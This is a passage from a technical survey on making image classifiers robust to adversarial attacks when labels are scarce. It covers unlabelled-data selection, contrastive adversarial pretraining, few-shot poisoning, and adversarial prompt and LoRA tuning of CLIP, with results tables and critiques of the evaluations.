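If only some of the extra images matter, training on those alone would save time. An image deep inside its class is hard to push across the decision boundary, so training on it does little to help the network resist attacks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore look for images close to the boundary.

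They find these with the ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels, because attacking every image would be slow. They take each unlabelled image's features from the layer just before the output and group them with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. If an image is at distance d₁ from its nearest centre and d₂ from the next, a small difference d₂ − d₁ means it lies between two clusters and probably near a boundary. They pick the images with the smallest differences and add a random sample of the rest, because a network trained only on borderline cases overfits to them. On CIFAR-10, a mix of 40% borderline and 60% random images worked best.

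The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with the 500,000 web images.

| Extra images | Choice | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 50,000 | Random | 52.4% | 14.3 hours |
| 50,000 | Boundary method | 55.3% | 14.8 hours |
| 100,000 | Random | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
| 100,000 | Boundary method | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| 500,000 | All, stopped halfway | 57.6% | 14.3 hours |
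| 500,000 | All, full training | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |

A fifth of the extra images gave almost the full benefit, and a well-chosen subset clearly beat a random one. On SVHN, a tenth of the images gave 75.2% robust accuracy, compared with 75.3% for all of them. The paper bases its claim that the method needs five to ten times less extra data on these results.

With web images, the main benefit of selecting a subset is a smaller dataset to store. Selection contributes less to the time saved, because stopping training on the full dataset halfway gives nearly the same accuracy as training on the selected fifth of the data, in about the same time. A different learning-rate schedule also raised accuracy on the full dataset to 59.8%, two percentage points above the best subset.

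The case for selecting a subset is stronger for generated images, where full training took longer. Generating a million images and training on all of them took 61.0 hours. Training on a selected fifth of them cut the total to 19.1 hours and lowered robust accuracy from 58.4% to 57.2%. Stopping the full run at the same point gave only 55.9%.

Ghosh and colleagues saved more time by adjusting the diffusion model to produce borderline images directly, which reduced the number of images needed from a million to 200,000. The total time fell to 15.7 hours, about a quarter of the original, with 57.4% robust accuracy. Adjusting the model too much makes the images unrecognisable, and robustness then declines.

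They also tried the selection method on chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images and several thousand unlabelled ones from another collection. Robust accuracy under PGD was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them. The test set had only about 170 images, so the three-point advantage over random selection is about five X-rays.

### Stronger training attacks for partly labelled data

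The selection method changes which images the network trains on, while *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) changes the training attack. An ordinary attack stops being useful once it has found one fragile pattern that changes the prediction. If the network recognises a digit partly by its colour and partly by its size, an attack on colour alone does not stop it from relying on size.

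Their method, WSCAT, gives the attack a second goal. Besides changing the prediction, it must move the image's internal features away from those of its class:

max over x′ of [ KL( p(x), p(x′) ) + β · C(z′) ]

Here p(x) is the network's current prediction for the image x, z′ stands for the features of the attacked image x′, and β weights the second goal. C is a contrastive loss, meaning one that compares the features of different images:

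C(z′) = − average over j in P of log( exp s(z′, zⱼ) / Σₖ exp s(z′, zₖ) )

The function s measures similarity, the sum runs over all images in the batch, and P contains those that the network currently assigns to the same class as x. C is therefore large when the attacked image no longer resembles its own class. Since P depends on current predictions, the attack works on unlabelled images too. The researchers then train the network to resist this attack while fitting the true labels and pseudo-labels. If β is too large, the attack damages features that identify the class, so they choose β using held-out data.

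With 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, WSCAT reached 52.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.9% for robust self-training and 25.4% for TRADES trained on the labelled images alone. WSCAT's robust accuracy is close to the 53.4% average that Bunzel reported for models trained on fully labelled data. WSCAT also had higher clean accuracy than robust self-training, at 80.9% compared with 73.2%.

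WSCAT's lead over self-training may be smaller than it looks. In this comparison, WSCAT had 58.5% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and self-training had 46.1%, a gap of about twelve points. But in 2019 Uesato and colleagues had reported 54.1% under a similar attack, with the same number of labels and fewer unlabelled images, which would reduce the gap to about four points.

Better pseudo-labels account for a little under half of WSCAT's improvement over robust self-training on CIFAR-10. WSCAT gets its pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that also learns from the unlabelled images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Mean Teacher with an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training, the average of clean and robust accuracies fell from 59.4% to 54.9%. Robust self-training itself averaged 49.2%.

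On harder datasets they account for more than half, and the results are much weaker. With 10,000 labels, WSCAT had 21.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with small images, it had 7.3%, which is twice the figure for self-training but far too low to be useful.

### Wrong labels, irrelevant images and very few labels

To measure the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled CIFAR-10 images and varied the error rate of the pseudo-labels. When they replaced labels at random, robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 20%. At an error rate of about 50%, it had dropped by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than without the unlabelled images.

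A real classifier's errors are harder to average out because it tends to make the same mistake on similar images. Even so, pseudo-labels from a classifier with a 48% error rate improved robust accuracy by 6.3 points.

This is consistent with the Gaussian model, where pseudo-labels that are wrong half the time are worthless, because that model has only two classes. With ten classes and random errors, a 50% error rate still leaves the correct label about nine times as common as any particular wrong one. A wrongly labelled image can also teach the network to keep its prediction stable under attack.

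Irrelevant images do more harm. When Uesato and colleagues took their 32,000 unlabelled images from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. That was still 16.2 points higher than with the 4,000 labelled images alone.

Carmon and colleagues mixed their 500,000 selected images with random web images in different proportions. Adversarial training worked about as well with 80% relevant images as with the full selection, and 50% still improved results noticeably. Adding only irrelevant images made almost no difference and did no harm. Training for randomised smoothing was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and its results got worse when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

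When they kept only 8,000 labels and treated all the other images as unlabelled, self-training matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, robust accuracy was only two points lower. However, the classifier that picked the 500,000 web images was trained on all 50,000 labels, so the experiment used more label information than these counts suggest. Someone who starts with 2,000 labels would have to select the images with a much weaker classifier.

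Ghosh and colleagues used the smallest labelled set, with only 500 CIFAR-10 images. They took pseudo-labels from CLIP, a model trained on internet images and captions, whose 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not depend on the number of labels available. They added 50,000 selected web images to each labelled set. Robust accuracy under PGD was 40.5% with 500 labelled images, 43.2% with 5,000, 47.7% with 10,000 and 57.4% with 50,000.

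The pseudo-labeller's accuracy stayed the same, so it cannot explain this 17-point rise. But the experiment left out the remaining CIFAR-10 images instead of using them without labels, so the number of closely matching images fell along with the number of labels. The difference may therefore come mainly from a shortage of suitable images, which accurate pseudo-labels cannot fix.

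## Robust pretraining without labels

Pseudo-labels are unreliable when the classifier that supplies them was trained on only a few hundred labels. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this problem by using labels only in the last step. An encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features, first learns from unlabelled images. A small classifier then learns the task from the features and the available labels. With ResNet-18, a common encoder, a linear classifier for ten classes has about 5,000 weights, while the encoder has about 11 million, so far fewer weights have to be learned from labels.

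This works well for ordinary accuracy. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that a network pretrained this way and fine-tuned on 1% of the labels was more accurate than AlexNet, an older network trained on all of them.

### Contrastive learning and its adversarial form

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a standard version, randomly crops and recolours each image twice to make two views. The encoder and a small extra network, which researchers discard after training, turn the views into vectors z₁ and z₂. Training minimises a contrastive loss like the one in WSCAT, except that z₁ has only one match, its partner z₂:

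L(z₁, z₂) = − log [ exp( s(z₁, z₂) / t ) / Σₖ exp( s(z₁, zₖ) / t ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and t is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including z₂.

SimCLR pretraining alone gives almost no adversarial robustness. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) reports 86.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear classifier on an ordinary SimCLR encoder. Under PGD attack, accuracy fell to 0.1% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and to zero at 8/255.

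The adversarial form adds an attacker who alters one view, v₁, to push its features away from those of the other view, v₂:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L( z(v₁ + δ), z(v₂) ) ]

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with a contrastive loss replacing the classification loss, so neither the attack nor the training needs labels. PGD again approximates the inner maximization.

For example, take t = 0.5 and a batch in which v₁ has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two views of other images. The loss is 0.34. If an attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises one of the other similarities to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.25. Training then updates the encoder to bring the attacked view back towards its partner.

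### The first methods

*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) brought adversarial training into self-supervised learning before contrastive losses became the usual choice. Its method, AP-DPE, used tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, it reached 86.0% clean and 54.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later in 2020, two methods generated adversarial examples directly against the contrastive loss: RoCL, by Kim, Tack and Hwang, and ACL, from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

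Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, turned to the case where only 1% to 10% of the labels are available. They built on BYOL, a method that compares each view only with its partner and therefore doesn't need the large batches of contrastive learning. BYOL uses two networks. The online network learns to predict the target network's output for the other view, and the target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's. Their robust version, BYORL, attacks the online network's view:

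L = 2 − 2 · min over δ in S of s( q(v₁ + δ), z′(v₂) )

Here q is the online network's prediction and z′ is the target network's output. Because the loss doesn't push the features of different images apart, an encoder could give every image the same features. Such features would be immune to attack but useless for classification. Gowal and colleagues found this collapse more likely when they also rewarded the online network for making the same prediction for the clean and attacked views, so they left that term out.

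With 500 labels, BYORL reached 75.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, compared with 72.9% for the previous best method, which used all 50,000 labels. With few labels, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack as pseudo-labelling. Gowal and colleagues tested with a combination of strong attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, so weak testing is unlikely to explain the gain. These results are the best evidence that robust pretraining can make up for a severe shortage of labels. However, it still needs many unlabelled images, and BYORL's training took a lot of compute, with 1,000 passes through the data and 40 attack steps per update.

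Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) noted in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* that the earlier contrastive methods RoCL and ACL attacked random crops, which may show only a small part of the image, whereas an attacker at test time alters the whole image. Their method, AdvCL, leaves the two crops unaltered and adds the attacked full image as a third view. In their tests, pretraining with attacks on crops gave at most 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD, and attacking the full image raised this to 50.2%.

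AdvCL adds a further view that contains only the image's fine detail, which raised robust accuracy by just 0.3 points. It also groups the unlabelled images into clusters and trains the encoder to predict each image's cluster under attack, which helps the features separate the classes. Removing the clusters lowered robust accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9%.

### Three ways to add a classifier

Robust features are useful only if the model is still robust after the final classifier is trained. Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on clean images. This takes little compute, but all the robustness has to come from pretraining. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also freezes the encoder but trains the layer on attacked images. Full adversarial fine-tuning updates every weight on attacked images, so the pretrained encoder is only a starting point. It also requires the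 compute for adversarial training again.

Fan and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy. The supervised row is for an encoder trained with ordinary adversarial training, which uses labels.

| Pretraining | Standard linear, PGD | Adversarial linear, PGD | Standard linear, AutoAttack | Full adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
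| Supervised | 44.4% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| AP-DPE | 18.2% | – | 16.1% | 48.1% |
| RoCL | 39.5% | 43.1% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 42.9% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 52.0% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

After full adversarial fine-tuning, the four self-supervised methods are within two points of each other and two to four points above supervised pretraining. The choice among the four therefore makes little difference to a user who can fine-tune this way. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) also found that adversarial training works better when it starts from a self-supervised encoder than from random weights.

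The choice of pretraining method matters much more when the encoder stays frozen. Under AutoAttack, standard linear fine-tuning keeps about 86% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial fine-tuning with AdvCL, 59% with RoCL and only a third with AP-DPE. AdvCL's advantage over supervised pretraining is six points under PGD but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack, so the PGD scores overstate its lead. Matching supervised adversarial training is still a good result for pretraining without labels.

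Training the linear layer on attacked images raised robust accuracy by two to four points here and lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The effect can be much larger when the encoder is less robust. With Ghofrani and Jamshidi's adversarially trained SimCLR, robust accuracy rose from 2.0% to 16.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 72.9%.

Fan and colleagues left out ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, because training the whole network on clean images erases the robustness from pretraining.

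### Ordinary encoders compared with supervised ones

Most available encoders have had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tests whether learning without labels makes them more robust anyway. It compares seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, all ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The tests include 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal attacks, which add one fixed change to every image.

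The paper concludes that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet, but its figures are mixed. The supervised network's accuracy averaged 34.5% over all 34 attacks. Four self-supervised encoders did better, led by MoCo v3 at 40.5%, and three did worse, including SimCLR at 32.1%.

These averages also include very weak attacks. Changing a single pixel left every network above 66%, while PGD with ε = 1, one of the strongest attacks, reduced all eight to 1.5% or less. The paper does not give the unit of ε, but it is probably one of a pixel's 256 levels, since on a scale from 0 to 1 an ε of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The usual budget of 8/255 would then be eight times larger. The differences between the encoders' averages therefore reflect how well they withstand weak attacks, and none of the eight is robust in the usual sense.

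The self-supervised encoders led more consistently when Çağatan and colleagues froze them and trained linear classifiers for other datasets, such as aircraft, flowers and textures. All seven beat the supervised encoder's average accuracy of 31.2% under attack, and MoCo v3 again came first with 40.3%. Encoders that lost more accuracy on ImageNet also lost more on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

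Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network narrowed the gap. It also reduced the correlation with ImageNet results to 0.12 for attacks computed separately for each image, but for universal attacks the correlation stayed at 0.88. Weakness to universal attacks therefore seems to come from pretraining and persist after fine-tuning, whereas weakness to image-specific attacks depends largely on the fine-tuning.

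On other tasks the advantage was small or inconsistent. In segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel, attacks cut the usual overlap score from 74–78 to about 19–20 for the self-supervised encoders and 16.5 for the supervised one. In locating people in photographs, three of the seven self-supervised encoders did worse under attack than the supervised one, but on COCO, a larger object-detection dataset, all seven did better than it. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that these attacks mainly exploit the parts of the model added for the task, which the choice of encoder does not change.

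Changing the network's architecture can also reverse the ranking of methods. MoCo v3 fell from 40.5% to 28.5% when a vision transformer of similar size replaced the ResNet, while DINO, another self-supervised method, rose from 34.2% to 41.7%. A method's result with one encoder is a poor guide to its result with another.

### Accuracy, robustness and training time

Adversarial pretraining is slow because self-supervised learning already takes hundreds of epochs (passes through the data), and every update requires an attack. Ghofrani and Jamshidi tried two ways to speed it up. One takes 16 crops of each image instead of two, so that the encoder learns more per epoch and needs fewer epochs. The other, free adversarial training, uses each gradient computation both to strengthen the attack and to update the weights, and repeats this m times on the same batch.

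The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18, an adversarially trained linear layer and PGD at 8/255.

| Pretraining | Epochs | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2 crops | 500 | 934 min | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| SimCLR, 2 crops, free (m = 5) | 100 | 157 min | 70.0% | 30.8% |
| 16 crops | 30 | 530 min | 76.6% | 28.5% |
| 16 crops, free (m = 3) | 10 | 97 min | 75.8% | 33.3% |
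| 16 crops, free (m = 5) | 6 | 97 min | 71.9% | 34.9% |
| 16 crops, free (m = 5) | 18 | 291 min | 76.3% | 37.5% |

The fastest versions took about a tenth of SimCLR's time and had about twice its robust accuracy. With training time fixed at 97 minutes, increasing m from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points. The version with m = 5 improved on both measures when trained for three times as long, so part of this trade-off comes from short training.

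The time savings are more convincing than the robustness results. Even the best result, 37.5%, is below the 44.4% that Fan and colleagues measured for supervised adversarial training with the same type of network. The SimCLR baseline is also far below their figures for RoCL and ACL. The AutoAttack results contain an error, since one method's accuracy rises from 23.9% to 26.6% when the attack budget doubles.

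### Protecting a frozen foundation model

Adversarial training usually takes too much compute for a foundation model, a large pretrained model that many users adapt to their own tasks. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a small defence in front of the model. The method, CRoPD, trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image into features and rebuilds the image from them. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times an adversarial contrastive loss on the features. The foundation model receives the rebuilt image, and the user trains only a linear layer on top.

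Liu and colleagues justify the contrastive loss with a theorem about a classifier that reads an encoder's features. If the classifier's loss changes by at most M times the distance the features move, then

loss under attack − clean loss ≤ M · √( 2 − 2τ( ln(n + 1) − L_con ) )

Here L_con is the adversarial contrastive loss, n is the number of other images it compares, and τ is its temperature, the constant called t above. A low contrastive loss means that attacks can't move the features far. In CRoPD, however, the features pass through a decoder and an undefended foundation model before they reach the classifier, so M has to cover that whole chain and may be so large that the bound guarantees very little.

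They tested CRoPD with a large vision transformer. On an easy task, telling aeroplanes from cars, they could also afford to train the whole model adversarially:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard linear layer | 99.5% | 19.1% |
| None, adversarial linear layer | 97.3% | 65.8% |
| CRoPD, standard linear layer | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| CRoPD, adversarial linear layer | 96.4% | 87.0% |
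| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 99.3% | 95.4% |

On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, CRoPD raised robust accuracy under PGD from 1.2% to 40.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 79.3%.

The attacks were probably too weak to establish these gains. CRoPD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.1% under AutoAttack, 26 points higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 56.6% under PGD but only 18.3% under AutoAttack, where it did slightly worse than an autoencoder trained without any attacks. Such erratic results are a sign of gradient masking. Until someone tests CRoPD with an adaptive attack, it is unclear how much robustness a pre-processor can add to a frozen model.

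### Transfer to new tasks

Robustness from pretraining partly transfers when the new task is also classification and the images are similar. Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10, then trained a linear layer for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. AdvCL had 25.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.3% for supervised adversarial pretraining. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network raised AdvCL's robust accuracy to 34.7%. Gowal and colleagues found that BYORL's features transferred to STL-10 and CIFAR-100 much better than features from pseudo-labelling or supervised adversarial training.

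A wider test was much less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) used DeACL to make an ImageNet-pretrained DINO encoder more robust. DeACL fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on unlabelled images so that its features stay close to the original's on clean images and change little under attack. The researchers then froze the fine-tuned encoder, trained linear layers for several tasks and ran two attacks at 8/255. One attack moves the encoder's features as far as possible without using the task's labels, and the other is PGD on the task's own loss.

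| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack on features | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

The attack on features can miss the most harmful changes because it searches for the largest feature movement in any direction. A linear classifier responds only to certain directions, and a much smaller movement along one of them can change its prediction. Tests that attack only the features therefore greatly overstate robustness.

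STL-10 images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for the hardening, which probably explains why some robustness survived there. Segmentation showed the same pattern as CIFAR-10. On one dataset, the overlap score was 0.51 on clean images, 0.30 after the attack on features and 0.02 after the attack on the task. In depth estimation, hardening reduced the error under a task-specific attack only from 1.79 to 1.71 and raised the error on clean images from 0.61 to 0.68.

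The hardened encoder offers some protection against an attacker who has the encoder but knows nothing about the task. This threat is realistic because many encoders are public, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes such attacks as a significant risk to every system built on these encoders. But an attacker who knows the task could train a substitute classifier on the same encoder and attack that instead. For a new task with a capable attacker, the safest course is still to repeat adversarial training on that task, which requires labels.

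## Robustness when each class has only a few labelled examples

Users build a few-shot classifier from only one to sixteen labelled images per class, called support images, so each one has a large influence on the result. An attacker can alter either these support images, which is called support-set poisoning, or the query images that the finished classifier receives. A defence against one of these attacks does not necessarily work against the other.

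### How one poisoned example moves a class

A nearest-prototype classifier runs the support images through a pretrained encoder and averages the features of each class to get that class's prototype. It then gives each query the label of the nearest prototype.

For example, suppose each image's feature is a single number. The five support images of class A have features 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, so their prototype is 2.0. Those of class B have features 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, so their prototype is 6.0. The boundary lies halfway between the prototypes, at 4.0, so a query from class A with feature 3.8 gets the right label.

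An attacker who alters the query has to push its feature past 4.0 to make the classifier wrong, and has to repeat the work for every other query. An attacker who poisons the support set alters one image of class A so that its feature drops from 2.2 to −0.8. This lowers the class A prototype to 1.4 and moves the boundary to 3.7, so the classifier assigns the unaltered query, and every other query between 3.7 and 4.0, to class B.

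Moving one of a class's K examples by a distance m moves the prototype by m/K and the boundary by half that. With 100 examples per class, the same poisoned image would have moved the boundary by 0.015 instead of 0.3.

The change to the image itself can be too small to see. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called ASP that finds such changes with projected gradient descent (PGD). ASP builds a classifier from the altered support images, computes the classifier's loss on some query images, and adjusts the support images to raise that loss. It lowers accuracy considerably even when it can alter only a small part of the support set.

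### Adversarial meta-learning

The older approach to few-shot robustness is meta-learning, which trains an encoder on many practice tasks that resemble the final one. Each practice task has its own support set and query set, drawn from a large labelled dataset. The method builds a classifier from the support set, measures its loss on the query set, and updates the encoder to lower that loss.

Adversarial meta-learning adds attacks to the practice tasks. Adversarial querying, a method from 2020, attacks only the query images:

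min over θ of E [ Σ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ, support), y ) ]

E is the average over practice tasks, the sum is over the queries in each task, and the classifier f depends on the encoder's parameters θ and the clean support set.

Attacking only the query images fits a situation where the user builds the classifier from trustworthy images and the attacker arrives later. It also saves computation. Some meta-learning methods build the classifier with several gradient steps on the support set, and attacking those images too would require a new PGD run at each step. The encoder learns to produce a robust classifier after ordinary adaptation, so the user doesn't have to run adversarial training on five images. However, no practice task contains a poisoned support image, so there is little reason to expect protection against poisoning.

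Meta-learning needs only a few labels for each new class, but it first trains on other classes with many labels. For example, the 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet contain 38,400 labelled photographs. Most recent work instead adapts an existing pretrained model, usually CLIP.

### Learning a robust prompt

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's features with the text features of prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar. Prompt learning replaces the handwritten words with a short list of vectors and trains them on the few labelled images, while both encoders stay frozen.

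Adversarial prompt learning does the same on attacked images. APT, the basic method, learns only text vectors. FAP, a later method, also adds learned vectors to the image encoder and, like TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images.

How much robustness this gives depends mostly on the frozen encoder. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, apparently started from ordinary CLIP. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, started from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose developers had already fine-tuned all its weights on attacked images. Both used 16 images per class, the same 11 datasets and 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On the classes used for tuning, the results were:

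| Method | Starting encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | Ordinary CLIP | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| APT | TeCoA | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| FAP | Ordinary CLIP | 70.5% | 38.1% |
| FAP | TeCoA | 72.4% | 57.3% |

Training settings also differed between the two papers, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps, and the encoder probably contributed. Tuning a few text vectors cannot fix image features that an attacker can change almost arbitrarily, so a user with few labels should look for a robust encoder before choosing a prompt method.

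### Attacking a region instead of a point

Adversarial prompt learning normally trains on one attacked version of each image. Jia and colleagues argue that a single PGD run often misses the strongest attack and that the prompt then overfits to one pattern of change. Their method, ER-APT, keeps nine altered copies of each image and improves them together:

1. Apply one PGD step to every copy.
2. Keep the three copies with the highest loss.
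3. Make three new copies by adding a little random noise to the survivors.
4. Make three more by blending random pairs of survivors.
5. Repeat, and train the prompt on the three best copies of the last round.

With 16 images per class and a perturbation budget of 1/255, ER-APT had 66.6% clean accuracy, compared with 65.3% for FAP, and its robust accuracy under PGD was 1.6 points higher. Jia and colleagues also tuned both methods on half the classes of each dataset and tested them on the rest. On these unseen classes, ER-APT had 53.9% clean and 26.3% robust accuracy, compared with 49.6% and 21.9% for FAP. ER-APT took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train as FAP.

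Both methods ran the same number of attack steps. But nine copies give more chances than one to find a strong attack, so FAP with several PGD runs per image would have been a fairer baseline. The AutoAttack results are implausible, because FAP's accuracy on ImageNet is higher under AutoAttack (41.9%) than under PGD (22.9%), so they don't resolve the question.

The paper also has a theorem that bounds the loss under any permitted change by γ + Lη, where γ is the average loss on the training attacks, L is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow with distance, and η is the greatest distance from any permitted change to the nearest training attack. Jia and colleagues say that mutation and blending keep η small. But with nine attacks and thousands of pixels, there is always a permitted change that differs from each attack by at least ε in some pixel. The clean image is already within ε of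 every permitted change, so spreading out the nine attacks does not tighten the bound.

### Robustness on unseen classes

A prompt tuned on some classes can also classify others if the user inserts their names. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial prompt learning damages this ability. As training went on, the loss on attacked images stayed low for the tuning classes but rose for unseen classes.

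They attribute this to shortcuts, features that separate the tuning classes well under attack but do not help separate other classes. In their toy example, two classes have centres at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), where the first coordinate is the real feature and the second is the shortcut. The classes are twice as far apart along the shortcut, so it is harder to attack and training relies on it. For the unseen classes, the shortcut is reversed, with centres at (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3). A classifier with the weights (1.5, 3) gives the first of these centres a score of 2.25 − 9 = −6.75, which puts it in the wrong class, and the classifier's robust accuracy on the unseen classes is zero.

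Their method, ADAPT, trains decoy prompts alongside the target prompt, which is the one the user keeps. A decoy has to classify attacked images correctly while staying unlike the handwritten prompt, which should push it towards shortcuts. The loss for the target prompt is

CE( x + δ, y ) + β · ‖t − t_H‖₁ + λ · cos²( t̄, t̄_d )

Here t, t_H and t_d are the text features of the target, handwritten and decoy prompts, and a bar marks an average over classes. The second term keeps the target prompt close to the handwritten one. The third term is zero when the average features of the target and decoy prompts are orthogonal.

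The next table shows the averages over 11 datasets at 4/255, half the usual budget, with 16 images for each tuning class.

| Method | Tuning classes, clean | Tuning classes, robust | Unseen classes, clean | Unseen classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, handwritten prompt | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ADAPT, text only | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
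| FAP | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| ADAPT, text and image | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% |

Tuning nearly doubles robust accuracy on the tuning classes. On unseen classes, most of ADAPT's improvement over APT makes up for accuracy that APT loses. The text-only version still scores slightly below the handwritten prompt on both measures, and the version with image vectors beats that prompt by only 1.7 points of robust accuracy, or by less than a point under AutoAttack.

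The decoys account for only part of the repair. The text-only version's robust accuracy on unseen classes fell from 15.7% to 12.5% without the term that ties the prompt to the handwritten one, and to 13.2% without the right-angle term. Keeping a prompt close to its starting point therefore matters at least as much as steering it away from shortcuts.

A larger encoder helps far more than either term. Chen and colleagues also tested a large TeCoA model with a handwritten prompt on ten of the datasets. Without any labelled examples from these tasks, it had 35.5% robust accuracy on the tuning classes and 40.0% on the unseen ones, which is better than any prompt method achieved with the smaller encoder.

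### From one example to sixteen

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues tuned on all classes and varied the number of images per class. They summarised each result by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, which is 2cr/(c + r) and stays low if either of them is low. For ADAPT with text and image vectors, again at 4/255, the averages were:

| Images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Harmonic mean |
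|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TeCoA, handwritten prompt) | 33.7% | 10.8% | 16.34% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 13.5% | 19.96% |
| 4 | about 45% | about 17% | 24.78% |
| 16 | about 51% | about 21% | 30.11% |

More examples improve both accuracies, but even with 16, the classifier correctly labels only about one in five attacked images. Other methods do almost as well. With 16 examples, the harmonic mean was 29.0% for APT and 28.4% for FAP, so the choice of method matters less than having more labels.

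### Low-rank adapters

Prompt learning leaves the encoders' weights alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes them, but only in a restricted way. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, so training adjusts only 3,072 numbers.

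In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) trained such adapters on attacked images. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, updates the attack up to ten times before each update of A and B. The table gives their ImageNet results with ten attack updates. They tested with FGSM at ε = 10 and with 20-step PGD at ε = 2. These ε values are probably in units of 1/255, though the paper doesn't say so.

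| Images per class | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary LoRA | 70.2% | 15.1% | 4.7% |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 42.9% | 30.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 | Ordinary LoRA | 71.5% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 65.9% | 45.2% | 45.1% |
| 16 | Ordinary LoRA | 73.4% | 14.6% | 5.5% |
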